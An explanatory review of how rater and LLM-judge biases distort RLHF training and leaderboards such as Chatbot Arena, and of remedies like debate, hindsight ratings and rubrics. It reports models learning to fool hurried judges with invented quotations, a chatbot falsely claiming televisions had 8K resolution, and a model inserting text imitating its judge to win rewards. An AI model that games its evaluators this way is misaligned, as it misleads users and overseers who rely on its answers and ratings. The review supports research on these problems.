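Raters can easily miss dialect prejudice because it shows only when someone compares conversations. They can also miss a mistake within a single answer if they don't have time to check for it, and then they have to judge the answer by how good it looks. This affects leaderboards as well as training.

### Three minutes to check a long passage

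Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, a judge saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the one it chose. The judge had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most of the 35 judges described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, and they could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

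The researchers could check the answers to both tasks. Readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the passage questions, and a program had to pass an average of about 34 tests to count as correct. After RLHF, the models were right about as often as before, but judges approved their answers more often. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

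| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

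Guessing would get half the verdicts on the passages wrong, so these judges were only a little better than chance even before RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, but the judges had only three minutes. They used all of it, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument. After RLHF, the model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves.

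The students' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it passed them all (0.49). The students mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. After RLHF, some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and the code was harder to read.

### A disputed cause

Wen and colleagues presented these results as an unintended effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that this made 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. Because the model received so little of each passage and the reward models received none of it, training could teach the model to sound right but not to answer correctly.

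They then repeated the training with the Arena reward model. They supplied the full text, switched to a newer version of Llama and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounted for most of the gain.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. Its code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges can't check a long text either. But their paper doesn't mention this limitation, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

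Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the part with human judges, so their criticism weakens the claim about RLHF more than the claim about people. The experiment is still good evidence that hurried judges are easy to fool, because the judges had the whole passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers once the model argued well. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool them.

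*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. The ratings measured satisfaction, so they can't show whether the evaluators would have caught these problems if asked to look for them.

### Adjusting Arena's votes for style

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote without a time limit or an answer key, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they may spend as little as a minute on a vote. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with expert ratings, but Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it checked. Surge AI sells ratings by trained people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The choice of votes to check could also explain some of the difference, because experts and visitors will agree more often when one answer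 is clearly better.

In August 2024, the site introduced a ranking that adjusts for style. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it is

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γz

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

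Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. γ measures how much length helps. The regression estimates γ and the models' scores together from all the votes. It can separate the effect of length from the scores because the same model writes more than its rival on some prompts and less on others. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

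Suppose that model A always writes 300 tokens and model B 100, so z is 0.5, and that A wins 55% of their contests. A's log-odds of winning are then 0.20, a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale. Suppose also that, across the whole site, an answer three times as long as its rival wins 60% of the time when the models are otherwise equal. Length then adds 0.41 to A's log-odds, so γ is 0.81. Subtracting the effect of length leaves about −0.20, which puts A about 35 points behind B. After this adjustment, B ranks first, and A would be expected to win only 45% of the time if the answers were equally long.

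The rankings of real models also changed, with GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropping below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rising substantially. Length had the largest effect of the four features.

The main objection is that longer answers may really be better. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge, a model that works through a problem step by step may write more and also be right more often. The regression would then credit some of that quality to length instead of to the model. In the example, if half of the advantage of longer answers comes from better content, the fair deduction is 0.20 and the two models tie. If all of it does, A deserves its original lead. We can't tell from the votes alone how much of the advantage comes from content. A randomised trial could help by showing visitors longer and shorter versions of an answer with the same content,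 and the three researchers said they hoped to run such trials.

The adjustment also removes only the effects of features that someone thought to include. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and positive or negative tone. Their method has the same weakness as the original adjustment, because a cheerful tone may go along with a better answer. Agreement with the user and unjustified confidence would be harder to measure, because a developer would have to know whether the answer was correct.

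### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. That version was not the one people could download.

The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. In these, according to the technology site The Decoder, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. In an example from Surge AI, someone asked it the time and got bullet points, bold text and emoji, but no answer.

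When LMArena tested the public version of Maverick, it ranked about 32nd. According to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A developer can evidently gain many places by tuning a model for votes. But the two versions may have differed in more than style, so length and emoji may not explain the whole drop.

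### Choosing the best of many attempts

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the site for letting companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. One company tested 27 variants before one of its models appeared in second place. In a simulation, testing ten variants and keeping the best raised the score by about 100 points. Cohere, which presents the research on its website, has its own models on the leaderboard.

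Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes arrived.

The two figures measure different things. If 50 variants are equally good and each score has a random error of about 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high, and new votes will correct it. But if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, the best of ten will be about 100 points above the average, and new votes will confirm its lead. Arena regards such a lead as a real improvement, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

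Arena is right about random error, but it assumes that people prefer the better variant. If the variants differ mainly in length or charm, private testing helps a developer find the most pleasing one, and new voters will like it for the same reasons the old ones did. Willison adds that knowing how many attempts a company needed would help people judge how well it builds models, but they can't see that number when scores go unpublished.

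Arena has since made some of its rules stricter. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 switch, but a developer may still tune a model for votes and release that version.

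Arena says its leaderboard now also shows a range of possible ranks for each model, so that readers can see when a difference could be due to chance. Arena counts more than 82 million votes, so random error is a smaller problem than tastes that voters share. Those tastes may spread further, because Arena has begun to rank some models with reward models trained on its votes, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Product Changelog*.

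### Better essays, lower ratings

People may also judge an AI by how the work felt instead of by what it produced. To test this, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research, in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 people in the US each write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them plan before it wrote anything. It asked who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, then offered choices about arguments and structure. Everyone used an ordinary chat assistant for the second brief.

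An LLM judge scored all 594 essays on seven qualities, such as the strength of the argument. The researchers first removed the formatting because headings had affected the scores in a trial run. Essays written with the planning version scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, so one of them would beat an ordinary essay about 58% of the time. The same people also wrote slightly better second essays, without the planning questions. Yet they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control.

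The researchers hired separate raters to score 117 of the essays. In the 107 used for the comparison, these raters found a larger advantage for the planned essays than the LLM judge did. The raters saw the original formatting, and the planned essays had more headings, so their preference may have been partly for appearance. But the planned essays' largest advantage was in how feasible their proposals were, which headings alone would not obviously improve.

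The users' lower ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. Planning raised the average time for the first brief from 16 to 28 minutes and made the work more demanding, and "helpful" can reasonably include saving effort. Each user had also tried only one version before rating it, so couldn't compare the results. But if a developer treated such ratings as a measure of the essay and trained on them, the assistant would probably learn to skip the questions that made the essays better.

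### When judges know that a score came from AI

The source of a judgement can matter as well as its content. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the five parts of the student's work were right. The fair mark was either 8, which made the 5 too harsh, or 2, which made it too generous. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

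When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a colleague's. Their own marks were on average 1.58 points away from the fair one with the AI label and 1.38 points away with the colleague label. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

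Goulas and colleagues think that a harsh AI seems competent. This explanation is uncertain because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after marking, and on average they considered the AI less able than a colleague. The result also doesn't show general trust in AI, which would have appeared with generous marks too.

This problem is unlikely to affect most preference labels. A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually knows that both came from AI, so the AI label can't favour either, and Arena's votes are blind. The experiment is more relevant when a person checks a score that an LLM judge has already proposed. Even then, it covers only one easy exercise per teacher, with the errors marked in advance. Harder work might make people defer more or look more carefully.

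### What a quick verdict can measure

How well a vote measures quality depends on how often judges can see which answer is better. Suppose that they can do so in a share q of cases. In the rest they go by style and pick the more pleasing answer with probability s. If the better answer is the less pleasing one, its chance of winning is

P(better answer wins) = q + (1 − q)(1 − s)

This is above 50% only when q is greater than (s − 0.5)/s. If judges prefer the pleasing style 60% of the time, a large vote will probably favour the better answer only if they recognise it in more than about 17% of cases. If they prefer the pleasing style 90% of the time, the threshold rises to about 44%. Below the threshold, adding votes makes the wrong result more likely.

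A quick verdict should therefore work well when the judge can see everything that matters. Visitors can tell whether an answer is clear, has the right tone, stays on the subject or follows a simple instruction about format. They also know better than anyone else whether it suited them. Votes can rank models on these qualities, and the style adjustment may remove something people were right to value when it is applied to them.

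Votes are much less reliable for judging the accuracy of a long summary, the correctness of a program on unusual inputs, or facts that the judge doesn't know and won't look up. Expertise helps only if the judge has time to use it, as the students with ten minutes and a working copy of the program found. Advice whose results appear later is also hard to judge, because nobody knows when voting whether it will work.

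## Whether raters' biases can be corrected or raters should be replaced

A developer who doubts raters' verdicts can correct the preference labels, correct the reward model, give raters more information, or use something other than raters. Many tests of these remedies examine only the reward model or people's verdicts, so they can miss a small bias that survives the correction and grows during training.

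### Finding the labels at fault

Movva and colleagues reversed labels on toxic requests, and Bharadwaj and colleagues added edited answer pairs. Both changed the data in bulk. An influence function, an older statistical tool, estimates how each individual label affects the reward model.

The developer first collects a small set of trusted comparisons. A training label is suspect if giving it slightly more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted ones. Retraining the model once per label would take far too long, so the method uses an estimate:

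influence of a label = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ g_label

Here g_label is the gradient of the error on that label, meaning how the error changes as each model parameter changes, g_trusted is the gradient for the trusted set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive influence means the label is harmful.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can detect biased labels, using 15,000 labels from HH-RLHF. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers and, in a second dataset, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. A reversed label had a higher influence than a randomly chosen unreversed label 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where chance would give 50%. Influence functions also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false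 alarms.

Because biased labels are rare, most of the labels the method flags would still be unbiased. If the influence scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the planted length labels means flagging about 790 of them along with 5,100 others. Some of those others may also be biased, since the original raters had biases too, but deleting everything the method flags would remove a third of the data.

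The choice of trusted comparisons matters even more. When the trusted set contained only good answers that were also long, the 80% fell to 20%, so the method mostly treated the planted labels as helpful. About 50 well-chosen comparisons are enough, but the people who choose them decide what counts as bias.

In a second, simulated experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores to adjust how much weight a novice rater gave to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The novice's agreement with an expert rose by 15.8 percentage points. Real raters might not be able to change their priorities so precisely. The researchers did not go on to train a language model in either experiment.

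### Removing a bias from the reward model

*One Bias After Another* leaves the labels alone and edits the reward model. Before giving an answer a score, a reward model represents it as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers took correct answers to maths questions, made a padded version of each, and subtracted the average h of the short answers from that of the padded ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that stands for padding. The correction removes it:

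h_corrected = h − (p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the padding direction. Two answers that differ only along that direction now get the same reward.

The researchers tested the correction on five reward models. Only the oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected by training them on data meant to remove a preference for length. A short wrong answer could then score higher than a long correct one. The correction reduced both the preference for long answers and the penalty against them.

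It also reduced the penalty for hedging. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterward, the reward models scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong and direct answers higher on questions they got right. A third correction reduced the effect of an answer's position in a list, though only in three of the models. With all three corrections, average accuracy on a standard test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

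Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On questions that the reward models answered correctly without a hint, they still favored a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user suggested it. Removing the agreement direction also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose has a related problem because it needs a detector that can identify false beliefs. A preference for the writing style of particular language models also persisted. The correlation was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

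The researchers then used the length correction to choose the best of 64 answers. The average correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests, and accuracy on maths questions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a language model on the corrected reward, so strong optimisation might still bring padding back in another way.

### Letting people edit what a model has inferred

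People whose choices train a reward model normally can't see what it infers from them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for putting these inferences into sentences. A language model lists reasons someone might pick each option in a set of choices, then condenses the reasons into a few named qualities, such as privacy or emotional depth. The method links each quality to a direction in the preference model. After each choice, a person sees what the model would infer ("you like emotional depth") and can correct it.

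About 900 people made 20 choices each, half of them between actions in moral dilemmas and half between films. Some people could only keep or delete an inference, while others could change its strength. The table shows how much better the model predicted unseen choices. The first column compares the named qualities with the same number of random directions, and the other two show the further improvement from the edits.

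| Choices | Named qualities | Keep or delete | Change the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +8.1 points | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | +6.8 points | −0.7 points | +2.6 points |

People preferred the edited description of their tastes in every version, including the film version in which deleting inferences did not improve the predictions. So their approval is poor evidence that an edit was right.

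Editing works best for explicit biases, the ones raters know they have. A rater who doesn't know that he favours long answers would probably delete a true sentence saying that he does. A developer training a chatbot might want that deletion. But Wojtowicz and colleagues scored edits by how well they predicted the same person's other choices. Those choices would contain the same bias, so their test would count the deletion as a mistake. They also tried the method on chatbot answers, without human editors, and 15 qualities captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

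### Judging after the outcome is known

A rater who scores advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the guess. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a shopper's needs, and a good purchase is worth 1, a bad one −1, and no purchase 0. Buying the television is then worth −0.6 on average. If a chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, buying it seems to be worth 0.8, so the shopper rates the false claim higher than the truth. The false claim loses this advantage if the shopper rates it after learning the outcome.

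Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this idea. A language model plays a customer who questions a shopping chatbot, decides what to buy and rates the service, either immediately or after a simulation has shown whether the product met the customer's needs. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

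The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Benefit was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
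| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed the problem. This remedy is also one of the few that researchers have tested with real people using a trained language model. However, the judges during training were simulated, and simulation is more reliable for whether a product has a feature than for what will happen if someone refuses to apologise to a friend.

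Rating in hindsight removes the advantage of misleading claims, but it would not stop a rater from preferring answers with lists. On a general benchmark, training on the shopping task raised the average score for avoiding made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while a measure of sycophancy barely improved, from 0.685 to 0.667.

### Giving the judge both sides

When a judge can't check an answer, a second AI can argue against it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether this helps people with strong prior beliefs. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics whether specific claims were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

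| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups, though for the sceptics its advantage over the single adviser could be due to chance. Part of the advantage comes from the set-up, because a debate always includes someone arguing for the truth. Only 49% of judges who had started out right still gave the right answer after a single adviser argued against them.

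In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above a coin toss. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. The researchers also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed significance.

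Neither of these studies trained a model on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using maths problems and a weaker LLM as the judge. Without debate, the judge's approval of the model's solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text imitating the judge or a critic. With debate, the same model also played a critic, which received a reward of 1 − r when the solution received r. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate, and stayed near its peak. Training against an answer key reached 77.3%.

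The judge's preference for length nearly ruined the method. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They also tried asking the judge to compare two solutions, as raters usually do, but the model learned to exploit those verdicts even faster than verdicts on single solutions.

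### Written rules in place of raters

In AI feedback methods, an LLM judge supplies the preference labels. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, gives a model a list of principles and has it use them to criticise and revise its own answers. The reward model is then trained on preference labels from an AI.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that such principles work best as prohibitions. A judge asked which answer is better has to combine accuracy, tone, length and other qualities into one verdict, which a preference for agreement can influence. Whether an answer reveals private data is a separate yes-or-no question. This is a good argument for clear-cut rules, but many prohibitions are less clear. People disagree about what is harmful, and a rule against contradicting established facts requires a judge who knows them. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and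 tone don't fit the scheme.

Cheng also credits Constitutional AI with making Claude less sycophantic than other models, citing Sharma and colleagues. That claim is hard to reconcile with their tests, in which Claude 1.3 readily admitted to mistakes it hadn't made.

A rubric is a more detailed kind of written rule. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, some desirable and some undesirable, and an LLM judge decides which of them an answer meets. Then

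reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for answering the question, 2 for sounding supportive and 1 for not endorsing a false belief. A flattering answer that meets the first two criteria but endorses the belief gets 5/6, or 0.83. A blunt correction gets 4/6, or 0.67. If whoever wrote the rubric raises the last weight from 1 to 3, the flattering answer gets 0.63 and the correction 0.75.

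A rubric expresses this trade-off as a number that someone can object to, whereas with raters it would be hidden in thousands of choices. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points to the same advantage, since a developer can trace a low reward to a particular criterion and correct it. But outsiders can object only if the company publishes the rubric, and using one moves the power to decide from many raters to whoever writes it. In Coyne's terms, a rubric suits a developer who wants judges to extend the company's own judgement, but it would be a poor substitute for raters meant to represent the public.

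An automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key, removes the judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats such a check as a rubric with a single criterion. A rater's taste for length or flattery can't affect it, but somebody still has to design it well. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and got faulty programs that people found harder to spot as faulty. Most open-ended questions have no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than either alone.

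### Are LLM judges less biased than people?

Rubrics and written principles state what the judge should look for, but an LLM judge still has to apply them, and it has biases of its own. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 LLM judges and reward models for up to 12 biases. To test for style biases, they took pairs of answers that people had compared, added a cue such as padding or a confident tone to the worse answer, removed it from the better one, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

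The share ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge. Some of these changes are noise. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but 291 from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, while Prometheus's fell by 20. Reward models also often stopped ranking the better answer first when it began with a statement of the writer's race or gender, although any irrelevant opening might have lowered the score.

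Zhou and colleagues did not give people the same test, so their results can't show whether people or models are more biased. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research in which human evaluators were more biased than the models, while *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did. On the COVID-19 claims, LLM judges told to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Without those instructions, the LLM judges reached 69.8%.

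A judge model may also acquire biases from its own training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier findings that judge models favour one position on the page, longer answers, their own writing, and text they can easily predict. They tested whether training strengthens the last of these biases in two small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Every version of each model, from the base model through each later training stage, wrote short stories and compared stories by the other model.

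Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their judgments of which of two stories was better. No trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as 1 percentage point, though the data are still consistent with an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. This is mildly reassuring for developers who worry that AI feedback will make writing more and more uniform, but the result covers only two models and ten story prompts.

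Other biases did get worse. When asked which story was more creative, the trained judges gave more weight to length and were more affected by the order of the stories. Zephyr's first trained version chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time when asked which was more creative, but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was better. A rubric that asks for creativity could therefore reward nonsense, and its author could not tell this from the rubric's wording.

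When one LLM judge replaces many raters, the same quirks also affect every label. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from their judge on each solution, which reduces random variation but not the judge's bias toward length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* adds that judges trained on human verdicts also inherit the raters' biases.

### Which remedy suits which bias

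Remedies for explicit bias should let people see a rule and argue about it, while implicit bias needs remedies that work even if the judge never notices the cue. Checking raters for consistency helps with random answers but not with a steady bias of either kind.

| Remedy | Bias it suits | Most demanding test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Implicit, if someone can supply trusted comparisons | Reward model with planted biases |
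| Removing a direction | Implicit, for simple cues such as length and hedging | Reward model choosing the best of 64 answers |
| Editing inferences | Explicit | Predictions of people's choices |
| Hindsight feedback | Implicit, where advice misleads judges about outcomes | Trained language model, used by 200 people |
| Debate | Explicit beliefs, and errors the judge would miss | Human verdicts; separately, a language model trained on maths with an LLM judge |
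| Principles and rubrics | Explicit | Trained language models, with LLM judges |
| Automatic checks | Both, where a right answer exists | Trained language models |

To use influence functions or remove a direction, somebody has to suspect a bias before choosing the trusted comparisons or writing the padded answers. Hindsight feedback and automatic checks compare the answer with something other than the judge's impression of it, so they can remove the advantage of a misleading cue that nobody has thought of. But they only work for questions whose outcome someone can observe or simulate.

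In the experiments on trained language models described here, the feedback came from LLM judges or automatic checks. No experiment compared a chatbot trained on real raters' choices with one trained on the same choices after correcting for bias, so how much correcting human raters' biases improves the finished model is still largely unmeasured.
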